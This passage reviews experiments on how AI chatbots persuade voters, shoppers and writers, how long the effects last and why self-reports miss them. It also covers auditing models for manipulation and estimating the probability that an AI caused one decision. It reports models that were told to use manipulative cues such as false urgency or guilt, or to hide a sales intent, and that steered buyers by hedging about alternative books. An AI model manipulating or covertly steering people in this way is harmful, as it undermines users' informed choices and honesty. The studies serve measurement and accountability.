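Another design compares two chatbots that argue for opposite sides. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that backed one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI before the 2024 presidential election, and that their preferences moved by two to three points out of 100. Scientific American reports later samples of about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

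Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Kamala Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. But support for Harris rose by only 2.1 points within the pro-Harris group, so part of the gap came from the other group moving away from her. In Canada, the gap between the two chatbots was 8.4 points for Mark Carney, while his support rose by 5.0 points within the group that heard the case for him. For Pierre Poilievre, the corresponding figures were 9.8 and 7.2. The gap between opposing chatbots therefore overstates the effect of a single chatbot. The rise within a group is also an imperfect measure because, without a control group, it may include changes that would have happened anyway.

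Even the smaller figures are large for politics. Vargiu and Nai cite a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. How much these conversations affect an election also depends on how many voters have them.

### Against human persuaders

Comparing AI with human persuasion matters because people would usually encounter other attempts to persuade them if the AI were absent. A campaign without a chatbot might send a canvasser or buy an advertisement, which would also change some minds.

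Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with short videos of human advocates in two experiments with 19,145 people. One topic was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower university fees that American states charge their own residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The chatbots raised the share opposed to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, and a video raised it by 5.9. The 5.9 figure is weaker evidence because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers had to derive the figure by adjusting a result from an earlier experiment.

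These percentages count people who changed to supporting the position, so they aren't comparable to an average shift of nine points on a 100-point scale. The amount of argument also differed, because the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over a seven-turn conversation, far more than an advocate can say in a minute. The result shows that a chat is more persuasive than an advertisement, but not that the AI argues better than a person would in the same conversation.

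Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that closer comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They matched participants live with an AI or a human persuader in the same text window, without telling them which. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average change each kind of persuader produced compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved people.

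| Persuaders | Number | Change in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters coached on the AI that beat them | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

How much the AI changed therefore depends on what would have replaced it. It moved people about 13 points more than a nonpolitical chat did, and about six points more than a professional canvasser did. Both figures apply to text conversations between strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than any of the people in the table.

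### How long the change lasts

Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month after the 2025 experiments. About a third of the effect on Lin and colleagues' American participants remained after the same period. The longest follow-up was in the debater study, where Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants to rate the issues again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

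The timing of a conversation is therefore evidence about its influence. Most of the effect of a chat the evening before a vote could last until the person votes, while the effect of one from the previous winter would probably have mostly faded.

The follow-up is also relevant to a common objection to these experiments, that participants guess what the researchers want and adjust their ratings to please them. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that mere politeness would be unlikely to last for months. That is a fair answer for the 1.9 points that remained, but not for the 11 points that disappeared, since politeness and forgetting would both produce that decline. The comparison with human persuaders is a better answer, because participants had the same reason to please the researchers whoever they talked to, yet the AI moved them further. However, they may often have guessed which partner was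 the AI, because it sent replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly.

### Facts, true and false

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the instructions they gave the models. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less persuasive than facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Two versions of GPT-4o, equal in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used to train a model.

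In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the effect of volume directly. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write them. When some of the AIs were limited to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the restriction changed both speed and length, the test can't show which mattered more, but it links the AI's advantage to how much it can say.

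More facts do not always make a chatbot more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-based instruction and found no overall gain in persuasion. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, forbidding the chatbot to use facts reduced the rise in support for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5. The ban made no significant difference to vote choice for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

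In the 2025 study, automated checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and professional fact-checkers' ratings of a sample agreed closely. The instruction to supply facts made some models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with the others. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, an author of both 2025 studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The false claims look like a by-product of making so many claims.

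Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots backing right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

Participants in the debater study were poor at judging whether their persuader was truthful. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A voter's impression that a conversation was honest is therefore weak evidence that the claims in it were true.

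### From opinions to acts

People who report a change of mind on a rating scale may not act on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the welfare of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form. The persuasive chats raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with neutral chats. In the first experiment, they also raised the share of their bonus payment that people gave to the organisation by 4.9 percentage points.

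The debater study ended with a similar test comparing the AI with professional canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

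These results contrast with the £97 lottery described earlier, in which talking to ChatGPT did not significantly change what people gave. In the lottery study the AI mostly endorsed what people already wanted to do, while here the researchers had told it to raise money. The stakes were also lower here, since people were giving away pennies, which is easier than giving away £97.

In the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instruction, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for signatures, raising them by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. With so few versions to compare, the data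 would also fit a moderate link between opinion change and signing, but they do not support using one as a proxy for the other.

The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but they increased signing mostly among people who did. An investigator therefore can't rule out a chatbot's influence just because a signatory had always favoured the cause, since much of the chatbots' effect was to get existing supporters to sign.

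Paid attention remains a problem, because participants had agreed to take part in a study for money, while someone scrolling on a phone can close the window. In the 2025 study, people could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee but continued for seven on average, which suggests that payment was not their only reason for staying. However, they had already set the time aside. Hackenburg and colleagues concede in all three papers that such engagement may be hard to obtain elsewhere. The figures are best read as the effect of a conversation on someone who has it, so they are useful when a log shows that a person did have one.

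Knowing the chatbot's aim may also affect how easily people are persuaded. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, which may have put them on their guard. In the petition study, the researchers told the models to conceal their intent. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of concealment.

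### Auditing a model for manipulation

AI developers use the same design to test models for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements.

In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in pursuit of its hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The control group used no AI and instead read a set of cards that also favoured one side. To show an effect, the AI therefore has to influence people more than slanted text does, and a result of "no difference" doesn't show that people were not influenced.

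The study separates two quantities. Propensity is how often the model tries to manipulate:

$\text{propensity} = \frac{\text{replies with at least one manipulative cue}}{\text{all replies}}$

The researchers counted eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
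- false urgency or scarcity

Efficacy is how often people switched sides or strengthened their view in the direction of the AI's goal, and how often they then acted on it, for example by agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

In the policy conversations, cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Because a user sees several replies, the chance of seeing at least one cue is higher. If cues occurred independently, a five-reply conversation would expose 84% of users to at least one cue when the model was told to manipulate, and 37% when it had only the hidden goal. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, but reporting only the rate per reply may still make exposure look rarer than it is.

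The rate of cues more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but the model was not detectably more effective on policy. With or without the instruction, the AI changed beliefs and got people to agree to sign petitions more often than the cards did, and the two conditions did not differ significantly. In the financial task, the instruction led the model to strengthen existing beliefs more often but did not significantly increase switching or investment. In the health task, the instruction led more people to switch supplements, while the model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The researchers suggest that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing.

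Individual cues showed no simple pattern either. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned others. These correlations do not show that guilt backfires, because the AI may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make the tactic look useless even if it helped a little. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

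### Reading transcripts alone

An auditor who has only transcripts can still determine whether the model tried to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues regard even a failed attempt as a harm in itself. A company that bans manipulative tactics can enforce the ban by counting how often the model uses them.

However, the cue count is a poor guide to influence. If a developer retrained a model and its cue rate fell from 30% to 9%, the audit would show a large improvement, but the policy results above suggest that just as many people might change their minds. The list of cues also leaves out selective evidence and most false claims, so a chatbot that makes 37 checkable claims in ten minutes, several of them wrong, could score zero for manipulation and still be among the most persuasive systems tested.

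Counting claims as well would help an auditor detect influence on opinions, since the number of claims predicted attitude change in both the 2025 study and the debater study. But it would not have identified the chatbots that won the most signatures. To measure influence, the auditor still needs a randomised experiment with real people.

Simulated participants cost less than human ones, but they are not yet a reliable substitute. Moore and colleagues had language models play the person being persuaded, and found that an ordinary model responded too readily even to a crude persuader. A version that explicitly tracked its beliefs behaved more like the human participants, although another language model judged the similarity. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in simulated conversations than in real ones, so simulation can distort counts of manipulation attempts as well as measures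 of their effect.

Testing real participants in one country may not be enough either, because results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The automated judge that counted the cues had passed its checks only on policy conversations, so the study has no propensity figures for money or health. Because researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm, the most that participants could lose was a bonus of a few dollars. The audit can detect a model's influence on decisions about small sums, but applying that result to decisions about someone's savings is an extrapolation.

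## Covert steering and what people report about their own choices

Randomised experiments are slow and expensive, so investigators often ask the person who made the decision, as the Home Office did with its asylum officials. Researchers can test how accurate such answers are by secretly steering people, measuring how much their choices change, and then asking them what influenced them.

### A bookshop with hidden promotions

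In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a test of this kind with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored, so participants who weren't steered would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

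One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. In one chatbot group, the chatbot also showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of those three groups also got a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. In another, the researchers also told the model to hide what it was doing.

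| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 |
| Same, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Same, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

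Placement alone had little effect. The search figure did not differ significantly from chance, and the two placement groups did not differ significantly from each other. Instructing the model to persuade added 34 points. Hiding the intent reduced that gain by about 20 points, but the model still sold far more sponsored books than placement did. The results were similar for all five models. Salvi and colleagues recruited the label and concealment groups two weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the two batches are slightly less reliable than comparisons within them.

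The way the models persuaded people may explain why so few noticed. In the group with open persuasion and no label, the models wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others, and they added caveats to the others much more often. They rarely lied outright. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had hedged about the other books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models chose how to treat each shopper, but it suggests that someone who checked the chatbot's claims about the recommended book would often have found nothing wrong, since much of the steering was in the unenthusiastic descriptions of the other books.

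### What counted as noticing

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured. The score was the share of those products that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero. A shopper who named four books, three of them sponsored, would score 75%.

In the openly persuasive group without a label, 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%. With concealment, the figures were 14.6% and 68.0%. The scores were low because most people did not notice the steering. Those who did could usually say what the chatbot was promoting.

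Some people also report steering where there was hardly any effect. A back-calculation from the published scores suggests that about 12% of the search group reported bias, and that the products they named were sponsored only about as often as chance would predict. An investigator who asked "did you feel steered?" would therefore hear yes from about 12% of the search shoppers and 15% of those who met the concealed persuader, although the second group chose sponsored books almost twice as often.

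The question was also about the system's behaviour, not the shopper's decision. A shopper can notice a sales pitch and either ignore it or choose the book anyway. The detection score therefore doesn't measure how many people knew that their own choice had changed. Finding the chance that the chatbot swayed a particular buyer takes a further calculation from the group rates.

### The label and the debriefing

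The "Sponsored" label made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. The data fit anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of four, so a label could still help somewhat. The label raised the detection score to 35.1%, but that is low for people who had both a warning and a label on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers saw the label without connecting it to the way the chatbot described the books. If so, the score understates what people knew, because someone can know that a book is sponsored, consider the recommendation fair, and answer "no" to a question about bias.

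Each participant could keep the chosen book or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again. In the openly persuasive group without a label, the share keeping the book fell from about 38% to 33%, a net drop of about one in seven.

Salvi and colleagues take this small drop as a sign that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction. The offer was too narrow to show that, because nobody could swap their book for a different one. Someone whom the chatbot had steered from one good novel to another had little reason to give up the second for a dollar. Most participants had already taken the money, so they had no book to reject. Standing by a choice after learning about the influence is therefore poor evidence that someone would have made the same choice without it.

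### Changed decisions, unchanged ratings

A person's high opinion of an AI is also weak evidence that it swayed them, as a September 2026 experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* shows. 240 Americans with stock market experience ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, age and values, without changing the evidence or the recommended ranking.

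With the personal details, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them, and those who changed or kept their rankings in the first group moved further towards the AI's ranking overall. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the AI's answers or of its correctness, intelligence, likeability, competence and ethics, or in their willingness to use it again. Matching the AI's conversational style to the person's personality did not reliably affect decisions or ratings.

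Answers did differ on one question, which asked how much the AI had influenced the person's decision. People who got the personalised arguments averaged 5.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 for the others. People can therefore sometimes recognise influence. It may have been easier to recognise here because the AI argued openly for a ranking that the screen showed next to the person's own, while most shoppers could not see the bookshop chatbots' motive.

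The gap is still too small to settle an individual case. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the personalised group would report more influence than a random person from the other group only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a benefits officer rates the influence of her summary at five out of seven, an investigator can conclude very little from that rating.

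People can also be influenced by an AI they disagree with. The further people's first ranking was from the AI's, the less correct they judged the AI to be, but the more they moved towards it, partly because they had more room to move. An officer could therefore truthfully say that she thought the AI was wrong and still have shifted towards it.

### Which source people credit

When people draw on several sources to make a decision, researchers can check whether the source people credit is the one that influenced them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues did this in *First Impressions* (September 2026) with AI summaries of Amazon reviews. They asked 278 people to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading an AI summary, and again after reading four customer reviews. A randomly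 chosen half read the reviews before the summary. The researchers measured each source's influence by how far the rating moved in the direction of its verdict immediately after people read it.

Participants then ranked the sources by how helpful they had been. They put the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases. For willingness to buy, the ranking matched the measured influence in 67.4% of cases. In 27.8%, people ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and in 4.8% they ranked the summary higher although the reviews had influenced them more. The figures for their attitude to the product were almost the same.

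Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. Most of the errors were underestimates, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because people ranked the reviews above the summary about 84% of the time. One participant said, "I listen to people over AI," and anyone who followed that rule every time could err only by giving the AI too little credit.

Helpfulness also differs from influence. If the summary comes first and the reviews then confirm it, the whole shift counts as the summary's influence, even though the reader may reasonably find the reviews more useful. The AI summaries did move people much more when they came first. The analysis was also exploratory, not planned in advance. People tended to rank a source higher when it had moved them more, so self-reports do contain some information, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.23, where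 1 is perfect.

### Writing assistants that lean one way

Autocomplete does not look like advice. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the now outdated GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to favour one side.

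People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it in their posts as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

Few writers noticed the slant. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who already shared its opinion and 30% of those who disagreed with it. Writers who shared its opinion had less to change, yet 34% of them said the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who didn't share it. The question's wording may explain this, because people who agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its text and could fairly say that it had inspired them.

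Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger follow-up study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than when they read a static list instead.

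About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and Scientific American reports that even people who used none of the text shifted towards the AI's position. People who reject every suggestion are probably the least inclined to agree with the AI, so it is hard to attribute their shift to differences in who chose to use the text. The AI had a counterfactual influence on these people even though they didn't visibly use its suggestions.

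*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, suggests how this happens. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they saw. The researchers say their work is not strictly causal, but it fits Naaman's observation, reported in Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), that writing with an AI does not feel like being persuaded. A writer who says "I only kept what I agreed with" may be accurate and still have reached a different conclusion than they would have alone.

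### Why self-reports fail

People can usually say what they think, but it is harder for them to find out what caused them to think it. Neither the officer nor an investigator can observe the decision she would have made without the AI. She has to infer what influenced her, and she is likely to settle on the explanation that seems most plausible.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested how well people identify the reasons for their choices. They gave 50 people who handle email at work a series of paired scenarios and asked which email they would rather have an AI draft. Across 750 choices, the effort of writing the email best predicted which one they chose. Urgency had no overall effect, although participants ranked it as their most important reason.

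The researchers call this a complete inversion, which is too strong because the average ranks for urgency and effort were nearly tied, at 2.06 and 2.18. Urgency also seemed to make people want help with routine emails and avoid it with unfamiliar ones. The study was too small to confirm these opposite effects, but they could cancel out on average even if urgency mattered in many individual choices. It is safer to conclude that people underrated effort, the factor that best predicted their choices.

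People influenced by an AI system may also misremember their earlier opinions and sincerely say "I always thought so." Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because they feared that people asked beforehand would stick to their answers. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, but the remembered opinions differed by 14% of a standard deviation in the direction of the assistant's side. The assistants had moved current opinions by about 20% of a standard deviation. If both figures are comparisons with people who wrote alone, subtracting the remembered opinion from the current one would hide more than half of the effect.

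People may also prefer to see themselves as independent. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a neuroscientist who gets AI feedback on her grant proposals but isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active". An anecdote can't show whether she is wrong. But the article also states that warning people about a biased AI does not help them avoid its effects. If so, confidence like hers offers little protection. Officials have a further reason to deny influence. An asylum official who must read all the evidence can't easily admit that a one-page summary decided the case.

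### Credit for an AI that changed nothing

People also make the opposite error. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 2,691 people on simple tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. On average, people predicted that an AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and it made people ten seconds slower on the easier tasks.

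The predictions and the timings came from different people, so the study can't show how wrong any one person was. It also measured time saved, not whether decisions changed. But using the AI did not correct the mistake. People assigned to use it on earlier tasks were afterwards more inclined to believe it was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had worked alone.

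The £97 lottery described earlier is closer to a real decision, and there too people rated the AI's advice highly, but what they gave did not change significantly. A person who calls an AI's advice excellent may mean that it sounded good, or that it matched what they already intended to do.

The wish to avoid blame can also lead people to overstate an AI system's influence. If a tribunal overturns the officer's refusal, "the summary misled me" is a more comfortable explanation than "I misjudged the claim". So an admission of influence needs checking as much as a denial does, for example against a record of when she opened the summary and when she made up her mind.

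### What surveys are still good for

Asking people what they saw or used works better than asking what influenced them, because they only have to remember an event, rather than work out a cause. Even then, people can underreport their use of AI. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* describes a German survey in which nearly twice as many people reported working with AI when asked indirectly as when asked directly. Many people evidently use such tools without thinking of them as AI. "Did you read the summary at the top of the search results?" is therefore probably a better question than "Did you use AI?"

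Asking about past use also works better than asking about general habits. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, people said they would prefer AI help on 33% of the tasks, but a separate group given the choice used it on 47%. The wording matters less when there are rules against AI, because people may hide use they remember. With these cautions, a survey can estimate how many voters consulted a chatbot before an election, but not how many votes the chatbot changed.

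Surveys can also record people's current views without asking them to explain why they changed their minds, as in most of the persuasion experiments. Similarly, an agency could have some officers record a provisional decision before the summary appears, so that it wouldn't have to rely on their memory.

Asking people is necessary when the goal is to measure awareness. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether shoppers can recognise paid promotion in a chat has to ask them, because sales figures don't measure that. In the openly persuasive bookshop, 22.3% of shoppers noticed bias, which is direct evidence on that question, though it doesn't identify the shoppers who would otherwise have bought a different book.

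## From an average effect to a single decision

Suppose a shopper in the bookshop experiment talked to the openly persuasive chatbot, picked a sponsored novel, and later learned what the chatbot had been doing. She asks whether she would have picked a sponsored book without it. The experiment gives only a partial answer, because it measured how much the choices of a whole group shifted.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, give the example of Ann, who took aspirin for a headache and recovered. A trial's recovery rates could have helped her decide whether to take it, but they can only put limits on the chance that the aspirin caused her recovery.

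### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity is the chance that someone who made a certain decision with the AI would not have made it without the AI. In Holland's notation, $Y_t$ is the decision with the AI and $Y_c$ the decision without it, and 1 stands for the choice in question:

$PN = P(Y_c = 0 \mid Y_t = 1)$

The vertical bar means "given that". This short form assumes that chance decided who got the AI, as in a randomised experiment.

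Let $p_1$ be the rate of the choice with the AI and $p_0$ the rate without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out how closely these two rates pin down the probability of necessity:

$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right)$

The hypothetical ministry's trial shows where the limits come from. Officers refused 60% of claims with a summary and 45% without. Out of 100 typical claims, let $a$ be the number that officers would refuse either way, $b$ the number they would refuse only with the summary, and $c$ the number they would refuse only without it. They would grant the rest either way. The trial then gives

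$a + b = 60 \quad \text{and} \quad a + c = 45$

so $b = 15 + c$. If the summary never rescues a claim, $c$ is zero and 15 of the 60 refusals depended on it, which makes the probability of necessity 25%. If the summary does rescue some claims, for example by pointing out a letter that an officer would have missed, it must also have caused more than 15 refusals to reach the same total. The number rescued cannot exceed 40, because officers refused 60 of the 100 claims with the summary. At that extreme, 55 of the 60 refusals depended on the summary, or 92%.

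The trial therefore puts the chance that the summary made the difference to any one of these refusals between 25% and 92%. More files would make the two rates more precise, but this range would remain. As *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows, even the best possible group data usually give a range rather than a single figure.

The lower limit is exact if the AI never pushes anyone away from the choice, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. Nobody can check this assumption case by case, for the reason Holland gave. It is also doubtful for persuasion, since a message can backfire through distrust, annoyance or a feeling of coercion (*Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, 2025). Average results don't rule out backfiring. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) discusses a school curriculum whose measured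 effects on students' views all went the way the government intended or were too small to detect, but some students may still have reacted against it.

Such a backlash raises the probability of necessity, because if the bookshop's chatbot put some shoppers off sponsored books, it must have persuaded more of the others to buy them for sales to be the same.

### One buyer and one bail decision

Applied to the rates that Salvi and colleagues measured, the formula gives the following lower limits. The upper limit is 1 in every case.

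| Compared with | Chose a sponsored book | Open persuasion (61.2%) | Hidden persuasion (40.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | at least 0.67 | at least 0.51 |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | at least 0.63 | at least 0.45 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | at least 0.56 | at least 0.34 |

Under open persuasion, about 61 of every 100 shoppers chose a sponsored book. At most 22 of those 61 would have done so if they had used the search page instead, so at least 39 chose one because of the chatbot.

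The answer for the same buyer depends on the alternative, which Dawid and colleagues call the counterfactual foil. If Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head, and her question has no definite answer until she says which alternative she means. If the buyer objects to the instruction to persuade, the fair comparison is the neutral chatbot that only placed sponsored books first. If she objects to the shop replacing its search page with a persuasive chatbot, the search page is the better comparison.

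Hidden persuasion raised sponsored choices by 18 percentage points over the search page. Yet a buyer who relied on that comparison could show only that the probability that persuasion changed her choice was at least 45%, which falls short of "more likely than not". This lower limit exceeds 50% only when the AI more than doubles the rate of the choice. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used this doubling as a test of responsibility. But failing the test doesn't prove the seller's case, because the true probability could be anywhere from 45% to 100%.

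Chance error makes the limits even less certain. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range of 0.55 to 0.70 for the 0.63, and 0.48 to 0.63 for the 0.56. So even open persuasion might fall below one half when the alternative is the neutral chatbot.

All these figures concern the choice of any sponsored book. The shopper might have chosen a different sponsored novel if she had used the search page. The chance that the chatbot changed which title she chose is therefore at least as high as the chance that it moved her to a sponsored one, and probably higher.

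The upper limit is useful when people often make the same choice without the AI. In the Wisconsin bail trial, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time with the risk score and 69.9% without it. For a decision that matched when the judge had the score, the chance that it would not have matched without the score is between 7% and 40%, so any given match would probably have happened anyway.

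That conclusion does not hold for every defendant. When the score favoured cash bail, judges required cash in 52% of cases with the score and 43% without it. For a defendant who had to pay after such a recommendation, the range is 17% to 100%. When the score favoured release without cash, judges agreed in 89% of cases with the score and 85% without it, so the range is 4% to 17%. A lawyer would be wrong to quote the overall figure of 40% to the defendant who had to pay.

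### An official who would have refused anyway

Suppose the benefits claimant from the opening example also has savings above the legal limit. The officer reads the AI summary, which mentions the missed assessments, and then finds the savings statement in the file. She refuses the claim on both grounds, and her decision is overdetermined because either ground would have been enough for her.

Now suppose she reads only the summary and refuses at once, without opening the file. Without a summary, she would have read the file, found the savings and refused because of them. Philosophers call this pre-emption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as two routes that might each have produced the outcome, of which only one operated.

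Under the but-for test, which lawyers commonly use, something counts as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. In both versions the claimant would have lost even without the summary, so the summary fails the test and its probability of necessity is zero. This seems right if the claimant only wants to know whether he would otherwise have got the money, but it seems wrong as a description of the second version, in which the officer read only the summary.

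Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the difficulty with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but most people would still call her throw the cause. Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation, meaning the causes of one particular event, tries to capture that judgement. In Halpern's modified version, something is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

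- Both the cause and the outcome happened.
- The outcome would not have happened without the cause, if certain other facts stayed as they actually were.
- Every part of the cause is needed to meet the second condition.

In the pre-emption case, we hold fixed the fact that the officer never saw the savings statement. Without the summary, she would then have no ground for refusal, so the summary is an actual cause. The savings are not an actual cause, because removing them would not change her decision, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

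The result is less clear when the decision is overdetermined. The officer did see the savings, so they would still have refused without the summary. Under the modified definition, the summary and the savings together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Under Halpern and Pearl's two earlier definitions, the investigator can suppose that the savings were absent, so each ground is a cause by itself.

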